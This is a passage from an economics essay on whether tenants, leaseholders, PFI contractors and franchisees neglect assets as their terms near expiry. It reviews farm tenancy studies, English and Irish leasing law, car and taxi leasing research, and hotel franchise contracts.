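Public authorities can also affect the condition of PFI buildings. The two sides have amended most contracts over the years, sometimes to save money. If an authority agreed to a lower standard in 2012 and disliked the result in 2027, blaming the company for all of it would be unfair. A busy hospital may be unable to close a ward long enough for the company to replace the pipes. If a council takes over a sound building and then stops maintaining it, an inspector who visits five years later may mistake the council's neglect for the company's.

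Sometimes the authority has little reason to insist that the asset be handed back in good condition. More than 300 schools with PFI contracts have become academies, which independent trusts run with money from central government. The council still manages the PFI contract until it ends, but it will not keep the building. If it spends heavily on surveys and lawyers, the academy trust gets most of the benefit. The council may therefore economise on supervision, much as a company with an expiring right economises on repairs.

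To decide who is responsible for a worn-out building, an investigator would need to know what the contract required, whether the company did it, and whether the authority gave the company access to do the work. If the contract clearly required a new roof in year 20 and the authority gave access, but the company kept patching the old roof, the company is to blame. At the hospital with the unspent lifecycle money, the authority couldn't even establish whether the company had done the work.

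Even proof of such a failure would not show that the approaching expiry caused it, because the company might have been just as careless in year five. The National Audit Office surveyed each authority only once, so its results can't show how upkeep changed over the term. But half of the authorities expected at least two condition surveys in the last seven years of the contract, and 13 of the 75 expected five or more. If those condition surveys used consistent measures, researchers could see whether roofs and boilers deteriorated faster as handback approached.

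## Do tenants neglect land, buildings and vehicles near the end of a lease?

Many farmers own one field and rent another, so researchers can compare how the same person, with the same tools, animals and skill, treats land he will keep and land he may lose. They can't make this comparison with PFI buildings. If a farmer treats his rented field worse, the reason can't be his character, though it might be the quality of the field.

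### Fast and slow inputs

A farmer gets nearly all the benefit of chemical fertiliser in the season he spreads it. Animal manure feeds the soil for several years and helps it hold water. Lime, which reduces soil acidity, also works over several years. Drains and terraces last for decades.

The table shows how much of each input's benefit a tenant collects before leaving, at a 5% discount rate. It assumes that manure works for four years and does about half as much good in each later year as in the first, and that the last three inputs yield the same benefit every year they last.

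| Input and assumed life | 1 year left | 3 years left | 9 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical fertiliser, 1 year | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Manure, 4 years | 40% | 81% | 100% |
| Lime, 7 years | 16% | 47% | 100% |
| Drains, 20 years | 8% | 22% | 57% |
| Terraces, 40 years | 6% | 16% | 41% |

Suppose each job on the land is worth 30% more to an owner than it costs. A tenant then breaks even only if he collects at least 77% of the benefit. At the start of a nine-year lease, the kind Young complained of, he will spread lime and manure but won't dig drains or build terraces. With three years left he has stopped liming, and in the last year he buys only fertiliser.

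A poor or careless tenant will probably skimp on fast inputs too, so a good study needs to look at both fast and slow inputs.

### Manure in Pakistan

*Land Tenancy and Non-Contractible Investment in Rural Pakistan* (Jacoby and Mansuri, 2008) did look at both. The figures here come from an earlier version, *Incomplete Contracts and Investment* (2002), which used a survey of about 2,800 rural households. Jacoby and Mansuri studied manure because a landlord can hardly pay for it or check it. Farmers collect it from their own animals, cart it to the field and work it into the soil themselves. Hired workers spend less than 0.1% of their paid days on the task.

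The comparison depends on 185 households that farmed at least one plot of their own and at least one leased plot.

| | 251 owned plots | 226 leased plots |
|---|---|---|
| Manure, kg per acre | 1,388 | 714 |
| Plots that received any manure | 46% | 27% |
| Nitrogen fertiliser, kg per acre | 43.1 | 41.9 |
| Phosphate fertiliser, kg per acre | 17.1 | 16.4 |

The farmers Jacoby and Mansuri studied put about half as much manure on land they leased as on land they owned, but nearly the same amount of chemical fertiliser. After Jacoby and Mansuri adjusted for differences in soil, water supply, location and plot size, the farmers still used about 600 kg less manure per acre on leased land. The small differences in chemical fertiliser were not statistically significant.

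Landowners might lease out their worst plots, and farmers might think those plots not worth manuring. The study therefore used the total landholding of each plot's owner to predict whether the plot would be leased, since people with more land lease more of it out, whatever the quality of a particular field. This barely changed the estimated gap. The method would fail if large landowners' plots differed in some way that affects manuring and that the survey did not record, but it is a better check than most tenancy studies make.

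The most likely cause is uncertainty about keeping the land, rather than sharecropping. A sharecropper gives the landlord part of the harvest, so he has less reason to work hard even if he expects to stay for life. But tenants who paid a fixed rent and kept the whole harvest spread no more manure than sharecroppers did, after the same adjustments. In the 2008 version, even tenants who had paid all their rent in advance invested less than owners.

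Landlords in Pakistan usually lease land for a season or a year and then renew. Tenants who had farmed a plot for longer put more manure on it, but they did not use more chemical fertiliser. Among 127 landlords with two or more leased plots, the landlord's identity alone accounted for 74% of the variation in the logarithm of how long tenants had stayed. Some landlords apparently keep their tenants and are known for it, so their tenants can think ahead.

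This is good evidence that the prospect of renewal protects soil, but weaker evidence about how tenants treat soil as a lease nears its end, because the survey recorded how long each tenant had been on the land, not how long the lease had left to run.

The damage was modest too. Using results from field trials in India, Jacoby and Mansuri estimated that turning a leased plot into an owned one would raise the yield of the main crops by about 1% in the first year and 2–2.5% in total, before counting the labour of spreading manure. Neglect that the survey did not measure could add to the damage.

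### Tenants and their landlords in Malawi

Comparing a tenant's rented field with his own shows that he favours his own, but not how the landlord would have treated the rented one. Ricker-Gilbert, Chamberlin and Kanyamuka (2022) tried to make both comparisons in *Soil Investments on Rented versus Owned Plots*. They interviewed 169 tenants in Malawi and each tenant's landlord, collecting data on 948 plots. Tenants there typically pay cash in advance and rent for only a year or two.

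Tenants were 11 percentage points less likely to put manure on a rented plot than on their own, a drop of 42%. They were also 5 points less likely to use compost and 5 points less likely to use minimum tillage, which disturbs the soil less, although the tillage result was significant only at the 10% level. The amount of chemical fertiliser they used did not differ significantly between rented and owned plots. The pattern in Pakistan was the same.

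Tenants did, however, put 61 kg more fertiliser per hectare on rented land than landlords put on the land they kept, about 40% more. They were 7 percentage points less likely to use compost, but the difference in manure use was not significant. Tenants in Malawi are usually richer than their landlords, who often rent out land because they need cash or lack labour. A rented field may therefore get less care than the tenant could give it and still do about as well as it would have done with its owner. Whether this counts as neglect depends on whether the tenant is compared with a typical landlord or with an owner who has the tenant's money.

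Landlords also choose which plots to rent out, and they were about 50% less likely to rent out one with a fruit tree, so the best long-term investments tend to stay with the owner. Tenants planted groundnuts on nearly 30% of their rented plots and 17% of their own. Groundnuts get much of their nitrogen from the air, so a farmer may have less reason to manure them, and the study did not adjust for the crop. In the Pakistani data, that adjustment shrank the gap in manure use by about 15%, so crop choice probably explains some of the difference in Malawi but not most of it.

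*Land Tenure Differences and Adoption of Agri-Environmental Practices*, which covers 4,233 plots in Benin, also found that farmers used more of these practices on land they owned than on land they rented, borrowed or sharecropped.

### Lime in Finland

Finnish soils tend to need lime, which pays back more slowly than manure. In *Land Improvements under Land Tenure Insecurity*, Myyrä, Ketoja and colleagues (2005) studied liming and phosphorus on leased and owned farmland in Finland. They found that soil on leased land was significantly more acidic than soil on owned land, and concluded that under ordinary cash leases, insecure tenure reduces improvements with a long payback period.

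Soil acidity measures the land's condition, so it avoids the problems with spending figures. But a leased field may already have been acidic when the tenant arrived. For example, an ageing owner might have stopped liming a few years before retiring and leasing out the land.

Myyrä's later thesis, *Land leasing, land degradation and agricultural productivity in Finland*, simulates a farmer on a fixed-term lease. As the chance of non-renewal rises, the farmer quickly cuts back on improvements he can't take with him, while yields decline only gradually. A landlord who judged a tenant by his harvests would therefore notice the change late, perhaps after the tenant had gone. The simulations address the end of a lease more directly than any of the field comparisons, but they show what a calculating farmer would do rather than what Finnish farmers did.

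### Why American tenants look more like owners

Tenants farm about 40% of the farmland in the 48 contiguous American states, and the evidence on how they treat it has changed over time. Soule, Tegene and Wiebe (2000), in *Land Tenure and the Adoption of Conservation Practices*, analysed a 1996 survey of 941 corn producers. Farmers who paid a cash rent were less likely than owners to use conservation tillage, which protects soil from erosion, but those who paid with a share of the crop were not. Both groups were less likely than owners to use practices that pay off only in the long term, such as grassed waterways, strip-cropping and contour farming (US Department of Agriculture Economic Research Service, 2001).

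Burnett, Szmurlo and Callahan (2024), in *Farmland Rental and Conservation Practice Adoption*, used the same series of surveys, with data on corn, soybeans, cotton, barley and sorghum from 2011 to 2021, and found few differences between rented and owned fields. The main exception was cover crops, which farmers grow between harvests to protect the soil. These were less common on share-rented fields, and the gap was significant at the 5% level for corn in 2016, soybeans in 2018 and barley in 2019, though it came mostly from outside the regions that grow most of each crop.

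Some of the practices are poor tests of how far ahead a tenant plans. Conservation tillage saves labour and fuel immediately, and a farmer who buys a no-till planter can use it on every field, so even a tenant in his last year may prefer it. For lasting structures such as terraces, the survey records only whether the farmer used them that year, so a terrace the landlord built in 1985 counts the same as one the tenant paid for. Landlords also take part in decisions about permanent conservation more often than in decisions about cultivation.

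Many American farm tenants also stay on the land longer than their short formal leases suggest. In 2014, tenants who had been on the land for more than ten years farmed 35% of the cash-rented area and 49% of the share-rented area. About a third of the land under each kind of lease was rented to the landlord's relatives, some of whom may expect to inherit it. Unwritten agreements covered 45% of the rented area. Burnett and colleagues suggest that this may reflect trust, but unwritten leases also make it harder for a tenant to enrol in government conservation schemes.

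The 2024 study compares averages, while Soule and colleagues statistically modeled each farmer's decision. Land quality could therefore obscure a difference between tenants and owners in the 2024 study, but adjusting for slope might make share tenants look even better. In 2021, 44% of share-rented corn fields had a moderate or steep slope, compared with 58% of owner-operated ones, and flatter fields need less protection from erosion.

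In a review of earlier research, Leonhardt, Salhofer and Penker (*Do Farmers Care About Rented Land?*, 2018) noted that renting seems to do more harm where leases are insecure or short. That would explain why there are clear gaps in Pakistan and Malawi but few in the United States.

### Who gets a long lease?

If short leases cause neglect, tenants with longer leases should take better care of the land, and some surveys have found that they do. Wilde (2022), in *Farmland Leases Benefit Environment*, reports on an Iowa State University study that found conservation practices were more likely on rented land with a lease of more than two years. But landlords who care about soil may both offer longer leases and choose careful tenants, so the length of the lease may not be the cause.

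Bandiera (2007), in *Contract Duration and Investment Incentives*, studied tenancy agreements signed between 1870 and 1880 around Siracusa, in Sicily. Landlords used long contracts for crops that needed more maintenance, where a tenant could do lasting harm that the landlord would not see. The length of the contract depended on the need to encourage this unseen maintenance, the cost of drawing up a contract, and the tenant's access to credit.

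An orchard on a twenty-year lease and a wheat field on a two-year lease may therefore both be in good condition, since the wheat farmer has little long-term work to neglect. Comparing their condition could hide the effect of lease length, because the landlords had already given the longer lease to the crop that needs more long-term work. Comparing the amount of long-term work done under each lease would overstate the effect, because the orchard needs more of it regardless of the lease.

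A landlord can also take on the work that has lasting benefits. *Contract Duration and the Division of Labor in Agricultural Land Leases* (2005) starts from the premise that a short contract gives a tenant little reason to supply durable inputs, while a long one can weaken the landlord's incentives. It found broad support for this in grazing contracts from the southern Great Plains of the United States. A tenant on a one-year grazing lease may therefore leave a fence unmended because the landlord agreed to repair it.

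The table shows how each of the main farm studies deals with time.

| Study | Place | Main comparison | Information about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacoby and Mansuri | Pakistan | A household's owned and leased plots | Years the tenant had already farmed the plot |
| Ricker-Gilbert and colleagues | Malawi | Tenants' rented plots, tenants' own plots and landlords' plots | Typical length of rentals |
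| Myyrä and colleagues | Finland | Leased and owned land | Chance of non-renewal, in later simulations only |
| Soule and colleagues | United States | Tenants and owners | Payback time of each practice |
| Bandiera | Sicily | Contracts for different crops | Length agreed at signing |

All of this evidence about the final years is indirect. A tenant who may lose the land next spring is always near the end of his term, so the gaps in Pakistan and Malawi suggest what a tenant on a longer lease might do in his last year or two. To observe this behavior directly, researchers would have to test the soil of the same field every year until the lease expired.

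### Tenant right and compensation in Ireland and Britain

Nineteenth-century reformers proposed paying departing tenants for "unexhausted improvements", meaning work such as drainage or liming that still had value when the tenant left.

In the north of Ireland, tenants already had a way to recover that money. Under the Ulster custom, a departing tenant could sell his interest in the farm to the next tenant, subject to the landlord's approval of the buyer. The buyer paid partly for access to the land and partly for the improvements he could see, so nobody had to calculate depreciation. The landlord could usually recover unpaid rent from the proceeds, which made the interest work like a deposit. The tenant's main risk was a rent increase, because a buyer would pay less for a farm with a higher rent.

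The Landlord and Tenant (Ireland) Act 1870 gave the custom the force of law where it existed and gave tenants elsewhere some right to compensation for improvements. An 1881 Act had a court fix rents, protected tenants from eviction if they kept to their terms, and gave them the right to sell their tenancies. Under later Acts, the state lent tenants the money to buy their farms, and those who bought no longer held a right that would expire.

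In England, the Agricultural Holdings Act 1875 grouped improvements by how long they last, much like the table of inputs above. Tenants could claim compensation for drains and buildings for up to twenty years, for lime and similar dressings for up to seven, and for purchased manure and cattle feed for up to two. Work in the twenty-year class required the landlord's written consent. Compensation for that work started from what the tenant had spent, regardless of how useful the work was, and fell by an equal amount each year, so a tenant who spent £200 on drains and left five years later could claim £150.

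Landlords could opt out of the 1875 Act, and many did. The Agricultural Holdings Act 1883 stopped them from contracting out of compensation and based the payment on what the improvement was worth to an incoming tenant. This rewarded work that was still useful but led to more argument between valuers. Landlords kept control over the most expensive improvements, such as buildings, by withholding consent.

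It is hard to tell whether investment increased as a result. Comparing the years before and after 1875 is a very weak test, because so many landlords opted out. By 1883 grain prices had been falling for several years, and many farmers were cutting back on arable land regardless of the law. English landlords had also traditionally paid for much of the drainage and building, so part of any increase in tenants' spending might only have replaced landlords' spending.

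The Irish evidence has similar problems. Contemporaries often credited the Ulster custom with the province's relative prosperity, but Ulster also had a linen industry that gave small farmers a second income, and tenants in other provinces sometimes sold their farms informally too. The prices buyers paid show that tenants could recover something for their work, but not how much of that work they would have done without the custom.

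As recently as 2019, Purdue University's *Incorporating Conservation Practices and Improvements into Cropland Leases?* advised American landowners that tenants need to know they will get the remaining value of their improvements if the lease ends.

### Dilapidations

Under English law on commercial buildings, the payment goes the other way, from the tenant to the landlord. Many business leases require the tenant to keep the building in repair and return it in that condition. Dilapidations are repairs the tenant should have done under the lease but did not. Around the end of the term, the landlord's surveyor lists them in a schedule with the cost of each, and the two sides negotiate or go to court.

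In *Joyner v Weeks* (1891), the Court of Appeal let a landlord recover the full cost of repairs, even though he had already arranged for a new tenant to alter the building. The ruling gave tenants a strong incentive to make repairs, including wasteful ones.

Under section 18 of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1927, a landlord's damages for disrepair can't exceed the amount by which the disrepair lowers the value of the landlord's interest. The landlord also gets nothing for a tenant's failure to leave the building in repair if, at or soon after the end of the lease, the building was going to be demolished or altered so heavily that the repairs would have been worthless.

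Suppose the missing repairs would cost £100,000, and a buyer would pay £60,000 less for the building because of them. The tenant then owes at most £60,000. If the landlord is about to demolish the building, the tenant owes nothing. The section is therefore meant to make tenants pay for letting a building run down, but not for a sensible wind-down like that of the bus depot.

When neither side knows whether the landlord will redevelop, a tenant may put off repairs in the hope of redevelopment. With an even chance of demolition, his expected bill in the example is £30,000. This is not necessarily a flaw, because an owner who thought demolition equally likely would also think the repairs worth half as much.

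Hidden damage and tenants with no money are more serious problems for landlords, as they are for other grantors. Even when the damage is visible, two surveyors can honestly disagree about how much a bad roof lowers the price of an old warehouse.

Other laws affect when tenants make repairs. The Leasehold Property (Repairs) Act 1938 applies to most leases of at least seven years that have at least three years left. It lets the tenant require the landlord to get the court's permission before suing for damages over disrepair. This protects tenants from harassment over small defects, but landlords can enforce repairs more easily in the last three years, when the protection no longer applies. A tenant might then let the building decline in the middle of the term and catch up near the end, the reverse of the usual prediction.

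The Landlord and Tenant Act 1954 gives many business tenants the right to a new lease, though the parties can agree to exclude it. A landlord can oppose renewal on several grounds, including that the tenant has broken his duty to repair and ought not to get a new lease because of the building's condition. This is a form of conditional renewal in which a judge, rather than the landlord, decides whether the tenant has met the standard.

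The size of dilapidations claims, like the number of PFI disputes, is poor evidence of neglect. Selection could also cause short leases and poor condition to go together, even if every tenant did all the repairs an owner would. A landlord who plans to redevelop in five years will tend to offer a short lease on a shabby building, and a business that needs a building in good condition may prefer a long lease.

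### Buildings on very long leases

Under a ground lease, a developer rents land for perhaps 99 years, puts up a building and hands both back at the end. The incentive to neglect the building hardly matters for most of the term, but it can start to matter decades before expiry because modernising a building takes a long time to pay back. Suppose a refurbishment costs £10 million and brings in an extra £800,000 a year for 25 years. At a 5% discount rate, that extra income is worth £11.3 million to an owner. A leaseholder with 21 years left would still go ahead, but with 20 years left the income is worth just under £10 million, so the leaseholder would not refurbish in the last two decades of the lease.

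Sale prices can't show whether tenants neglect buildings near the end of a lease. A building with 20 years left on its lease sells for less than a freehold one next door even if both are in perfect repair, because the buyer gets only 20 years of use. A fair test would have to compare the buildings' physical condition.

In leasehold flats, the person whose lease is running out often doesn't control the repairs. In many English blocks, the freeholder or a management company maintains the roof and structure and bills the leaseholders. A leaseholder with fifteen years left has reason to resist paying for a roof that will last fifty, while the freeholder would like one at the leaseholder's expense, so the building's condition depends on which of them prevails.

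Many English leaseholders also have a legal right to extend their leases or buy the freehold, under Acts of 1967 and 1993. Those who expect to use this right have reason to look after the property as an owner would. People who let the lease run down may be short of money or living elsewhere, and either could lead them to neglect the property even if they gave no thought to the expiry date.

### Mileage limits and wear charges

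In an ordinary car lease, the leasing company estimates what the car will be worth at the end and charges the driver for the expected loss of value, plus interest. If a car costs $40,000 and the company expects to sell it for $24,000 after three years, the driver pays the $16,000 difference, plus interest. Someone who drives much more than expected, or returns the car dented, would cause the company a loss, so under the contract the company limits mileage and charges for excess wear.

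Suppose a car lease has a limit of 36,000 miles and a charge of 20 cents for each mile above it. A driver who returns the car with 42,000 miles pays $1,200. The odometer makes the charge easy to enforce. But many leases give no refund for unused miles, so a driver who expects to finish well under the limit can drive extra miles and pay only for fuel, while an owner also bears the car's loss of value with each mile. Once over the limit, the leaseholder may be more careful about adding miles than an owner if the charge is higher than the loss of value.

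Wear charges are less precise. An inspector can measure tyre tread and photograph scratches, and the company can ask for service records, but it can't easily tell whether the driver raced a cold engine or braked hard at every junction. The driver also has no reason to keep the car in better condition than the inspection requires. A driver near the end of the lease is therefore likely to replace bald tyres if the charge is higher than the cost of new ones, and to care less about parts whose wear will show only under the next owner.

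### Leased taxis in New York

Schneider (*Moral Hazard in Leasing Contracts*, 2010) examined the driving records of all long-term lessees and owner-drivers of New York City taxis. Lessees had worse outcomes, and Schneider concluded that their weaker incentive to take care explained a sizable share of their accidents, driving violations and failed vehicle inspections. Failed inspections are the closest of these to a measure of upkeep.

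Careful drivers may be more likely to buy a taxi, perhaps because they have saved more money or plan to stay in the trade. Schneider dealt with this partly by following drivers who switched from leasing to owning. A naturally reckless driver should stay reckless after the purchase, so an improvement in the same person's record suggests that ownership made the difference. This comparison does not rule out every other cause, because people may buy a taxi when they are settling down for other reasons. Schneider also ran an instrumental-variables analysis of all the drivers, the general method Jacoby and Mansuri used for leased plots.

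Jackson and Schneider (2011), in *Do Social Connections Reduce Moral Hazard?*, found that the effect was significantly smaller when drivers leased from someone in their own country-of-birth community. These drivers may have more to lose from damaging the car, such as their reputation among people they know. A tenant's reputation with his neighbours may similarly protect rented soil in rural America.

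Both taxi studies compare leasing with owning, so they do not show whether lessees drive worse in the last months of a lease than in the first. Some of the harm from bad driving, such as a fine or an injury, falls on the driver no matter how much of the lease is left.

### Drivers who may buy the car

A driver who can buy the car when the lease ends has a reason to look after it. Weisburd, Bird and Ben-Porath tested this in an unfinished 2018 draft, *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in the Leasing Market*, using the company cars of an Israeli technology firm between 2005 and 2012. Employees could buy their car at a 15% discount at the end of the lease. The employer paid for fuel and maintenance, so the researchers used accidents to measure care.

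A tax change announced in 2007 raised the average monthly tax on leasing from 1,330 shekels that year to 2,790 in 2011, which gave employees a reason to consider leaving the scheme and buying. Among drivers who had leased their car from new, the share who bought it rose from 1% to above 8%. Among those who had taken over a colleague's lease, the share rose only from zero to about 3%, perhaps because they did not know how the first driver had treated the car.

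The researchers compared how the two groups' accident records changed. After the tax change, drivers who had their car from new had about 0.2 fewer at-fault accidents a year relative to the second group, which the draft describes as not statistically significant. For makes of car that employees bought more often than average, the reduction was 0.5 a year, with a standard error of 0.25.

That second figure is hard to take at face value, because the average driver in the data had only 0.3 at-fault accidents a year. The draft's own model also suggests a small effect. In the model, a driver who is certain to want the car, and can buy it for the price of one in bad condition, takes enough care to give it a 50% chance of ending the lease in good condition. If there is only a 10% chance that he will want it, he takes enough care to give it a 5% chance. A purchase rate of about 8% would hardly make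 most lessees treat their cars as owners do. The direction of the result fits the theory, but its size may be due in large part to a few accidents or to other differences between people who order a new car and people who take over a used one.

Weisburd and colleagues also cite Johnson, Schneider and Waldman (2014), who found that lessees had maintained the cars they bought better than the cars they returned. This could mean that people take better care of a car they intend to buy. It could equally mean that lessees treated some cars better than others for unrelated reasons, then bought the good ones and returned the rest.

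## Do franchisees cut back late in their term?

Unlike a driver whose car lease ends, a restaurant or hotel franchisee often keeps the asset, the building, and loses only the right to trade under the brand. These franchises are private contracts, unlike those for rail and cable. In a business-format franchise, the franchisor supplies a name, a product and detailed operating rules. The franchisee usually pays for much of the outlet and keeps the profit after fees. Lafontaine and Raynaud (2002), in *The Role of Residual Claims and Self-Enforcement in Franchise Contracting*, put the usual royalties and advertising fees at 6–10% of revenue. American contracts last about 15 years on average, and the franchisee might not get a new term.

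Franchisees can neglect both the premises and the brand in the last years of the term. A franchisee who owns a hotel can run it under another name after expiry, so he still has reason to maintain the roof. He has less reason to replace the brand's signs and décor, which will be useless to him afterwards. If the franchisor controls the site, the franchisee loses the building too, so his incentives are like those of any other tenant.

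When a franchisee lets standards slip, other outlets bear most of the damage to the brand. *The economics of franchise contracts* (Klein, 1995) gives the example of Coors beer. Retailers could save money by not refrigerating it properly, but this reduced demand at every shop that sold it. Suppose that a restaurant saves $10,000 by cleaning less, and the chain loses $50,000 in future profit as customers stay away. If $15,000 of that loss falls on the restaurant itself, the franchisee keeps cleaning because he would lose more than he saved. Near expiry, most of the $15,000 would be lost after he has left, so he cuts back, and the other outlets lose $35,000.

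A brief search found no study that tracks quality, refurbishment or inspection scores by years left on a franchise. The belief that franchisees cut back late in the term therefore rests mostly on theory and on how franchisors write their contracts.

### Klein on the threat of termination

A franchisor can often tell whether an outlet is well run, but it can't define good service precisely enough for a court to enforce. Klein argues that it relies instead on inspections and the threat to end the contract. Write W₁ for what a franchisee can gain by cheating before the franchisor catches him and terminates. Write W₂ for the present value of the extra profit he expects from staying in the chain, compared with a normal return. He behaves as long as

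W₂ ≥ W₁

Klein cites research that estimated this extra profit at about $500,000 per McDonald's outlet in 1994 dollars, while the initial franchise fee was only $45,000.

Suppose a franchisee earns an extra $50,000 a year and could gain $100,000 by cheating for a few months. In the table, the discount rate is 5% and renewal would bring another ten years on the same terms.

| Years left | Value of extra profit until expiry | Chance of renewal needed to deter cheating |
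|---|---|---|
| 10 | $386,000 | None |
| 5 | $216,000 | None |
| 3 | $136,000 | None |
| 2 | $93,000 | 2% |
| 1 | $48,000 | 14% |

A modest chance of renewal is enough to deter this franchisee from cheating. If he could gain $200,000 by cheating with one year left, it would take a 41% chance of renewal to deter him. Lafontaine and Raynaud similarly expect that the incentive to comply will fade gradually over the contract if the franchisee has little hope of renewal or of getting more outlets.

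Klein goes further and argues that if a franchisee is certain to leave and can't sell his outlet, the franchisor has no reason to pay for good conduct at any point in the term. The franchisor knows the franchisee will cheat in the last period, so it has no reason to pay him to behave just before then, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. This doesn't happen in the table, which is based on the assumption that the franchisor leaves the extra profit in place until expiry. Most franchises have end dates and still function, which suggests that franchisees expect some reward after the current term, or that few people reason backwards over fifteen years.

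In *Transaction cost determinants of "unfair" contractual arrangements* (1980), Klein described a franchisee's initial payment as a kind of bond that the franchisee forfeits if he cheats. Klein withdrew this claim in 1995. The payment is gone whether or not the franchisee cheats, so only future profit can influence him.

In *Bonding through investments*, Sertsios argues that up-front investment can act as a bond when the franchisor can terminate early. This is close to Klein's view, because Klein counts the future return on an investment as part of W₂ if termination would destroy it. A franchisee who has just fitted out a restaurant has years of such returns to lose. By year 18 of a twenty-year contract, few of those returns remain, so this protection also weakens as expiry approaches.

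### Longer contracts for larger investments

Brickley, Misra and Van Horn found in *Contract Duration* (2006) that franchise contracts tend to last longer where franchisees invest more in physical assets and skills. The relation was statistically significant and also held among the most established franchisors. Larger and more experienced franchisors tended to offer longer terms.

This pattern makes sense if franchisees need time to recover their investment. Brickley and colleagues treat it as evidence for the economists' view that standard franchise contracts are efficient, and against franchisee advocates' view that the contracts are exploitative.

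The finding does not show how franchisees behave as a contract runs out. A longer contract gives them more years to profit from an investment, but they may still cut back near its end. Comparing outlets on short and long contracts would not show this either, because contract length depends partly on the investment involved, as with the orchards and wheat fields in Sicily.

A longer contract also has a drawback for the franchisor. Lafontaine and Raynaud point out that courts may be reluctant to let it end a long contract early. With a short contract, it can wait for expiry and refuse to renew. A franchisor that worries about misconduct may therefore prefer short terms, even though franchisees then reach their last year sooner.

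### What the hotel data cover

Hotel franchises usually last twenty years. In *An Empirical Analysis of Self-Enforcement Mechanisms*, Kosová and Sertsios (2018; details here are from their 2016 manuscript) studied 5,547 American hotels that opened as franchises between 2000 and 2008. They reasoned that a franchisor would find distant hotels harder to inspect, and so would want the owners of those hotels to have more to lose.

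Hotels more than 1,500 miles from the franchisor's headquarters were two or three rooms larger (the average was 92 rooms) and 21% more likely to belong to a high-quality brand. They also earned more revenue. Hotels managed by the parent companies did not show this pattern, which makes it less likely that distant markets simply suit bigger hotels.

Losing the brand is expensive. A hotel that changes its parent company loses slightly more than two months' normal revenue during the switch. Renovating for the new brand would cost an average-sized hotel in the cheaper tier another $316,000 to $868,000.

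The threat of that bill is much weaker if the hotel is going to leave anyway. Suppose the switch costs $600,000. A hotel that expects renewal would lose the full amount if the franchisor terminated its contract. If the hotel is certain to leave in two years, it will have to pay the $600,000 regardless, so termination would cost it about $56,000 for paying two years early, plus two years of whatever extra profit the brand brings in.

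Kosová and Sertsios can't test this, because they observed each hotel for only about four years on average. In their data, when a hotel switches parent companies, the number of rooms on offer starts to fall six months before it joins the new one and does not recover until about two months afterwards. They attribute this mostly to renovation, since hotels tend to close a few rooms at a time during the work. A researcher with only the room counts might think a hotel was neglecting its old brand when it was preparing for the next one.

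Hotel chains could probably provide a better test. They inspect their franchised hotels and know when each contract ends, so they could compare inspection scores by years remaining. Comparing franchised hotels with hotels of the same age and brand that the chain manages itself would help separate the effect of expiry from ordinary ageing.

### Renovation at sale or renewal

*Hotel franchise agreements what owners focus on*, a guide by the law firm Carlton Fields, tells owners to expect to replace "soft goods", such as carpets and curtains, every five to six years and furniture every ten to twelve. The brand also requires a major renovation, known as a property improvement plan, whenever the owner sells the hotel and at other times the brand chooses. It can therefore make one a condition of a new term.

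Such a plan repairs past neglect, so an owner who has maintained the hotel well should have less to do. But it also gives owners a reason to wait. Suppose the carpets are due for replacement in year 18, and the owner expects the brand to require a new design at renewal in year 20. He would have to tear out new carpets after only two years. An owner who fully intends to stay may therefore let the hotel grow shabby just before renewal. This could be sensible timing, although guests who stay before then may think less of the whole chain.

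The franchisor can punish neglect during the term, sometimes without ending the contract. Lewitt Hackman's *Hilton Franchisee Gets Iced* says that Hilton can remove a non-compliant hotel from its advertising channels, suspend it from the reservation service or charge extra fees. These penalties cost the owner money immediately, so they can work even in the last year. Termination can also be quick. Whiteford's *Enforcing Quality Standards in Hotel Franchise Agreements* describes a case in which Travelodge gave a hotel ninety days' notice over poor quality, reinspected it and confirmed the termination when it failed.

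According to Carlton Fields, all the major hotel brands also require a personal guarantee. The franchisee's owner may then be personally liable for breaches of the contract, which makes it harder to take the money and close the company, as a PFI investor can.

### The franchisee's reasons for holding back

Franchisees may also cut back late in their term to protect themselves against the franchisor. The Strategic Organizing Center, a union-backed advocacy group, found some franchise contracts that give no right to renewal, some that allow renewal only on materially different terms, and some that let the franchisor demand remodelling before a sale. The group campaigns on the subject, however, and may have picked out the harshest terms.

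In the repair example, a modest chance of renewal was enough to justify the work with five years left. That chance isn't enough if the franchisor will require the franchisee to redo the work at renewal, or will raise its fees by as much as the work brings in. The franchisee then gains nothing from the repair in the new term, so he won't make it even if he is certain to stay. The outlet still runs down, but because of the franchisor's terms rather than the risk of losing the franchise.

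Franchisors sometimes act against their own franchisees. Klein describes how Fotomat, a photo-processing chain, drove its franchisees out of business by opening too many company-run outlets and raising the franchisees' costs. He thinks Fotomat had found that it could run outlets more cheaply with employees. He also considers such conduct relatively rare, since people usually know what they are agreeing to and market conditions seldom change enough to make it worthwhile.

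*Incomplete Contracts and Opportunism in Franchising Arrangements* examines whether misconduct by franchisees or by franchisors matters more, using state laws that restrict a franchisor's right to terminate. If franchisees mainly feared that franchisors would seize profitable outlets, these laws should have made franchising more attractive. Among fast-food outlets, the laws reduced franchising, which suggests that franchisors rely on termination to control their franchisees. The study doesn't show that misconduct is more common near expiry.

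Royalties also discourage investment, as they did in gas drilling, but they do so from the first year of the contract to the last.

A franchisee may also stay on past the contract's end date. The International Franchise Association's *It Expired When* (2026) discusses franchisees who carry on after their contracts expire. In one case, a franchisee had continued for about a year, and the Alabama Supreme Court held that the two sides had agreed to a new contract on the original terms. Other courts may treat the arrangement differently, depending on how both sides behaved. A franchisee who thinks he may stay on for another term has more reason to keep up standards than one who knows when he will leave.

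### Selling the outlet

Klein's solution to the last-period problem is to let franchisees sell their outlets. A buyer will pay more for an outlet in good standing, so a franchisee about to retire can still gain from looking after it. The Ulster custom similarly let departing farm tenants sell their interest in the farm.

The sale works as an incentive only if the buyer gets enough time. In the earlier example, a buyer who takes over with one year left and no prospect of renewal would pay at most $48,000 for the extra profit. A buyer who gets a fresh ten-year term from the franchisor would pay at most $386,000. The incentive to sell therefore depends on whether the franchisor will grant a new term, much as renewal does.

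A buyer can inspect the kitchen and the accounts, and will pay less for a hotel that needs an expensive improvement plan. But the buyer has little reason to care whether the seller's poor service has cost other outlets customers. The franchisor can deal with this by refusing to approve the sale, and some contracts in the Strategic Organizing Center's analysis let it do so while the franchisee is in breach.

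### Owning several outlets

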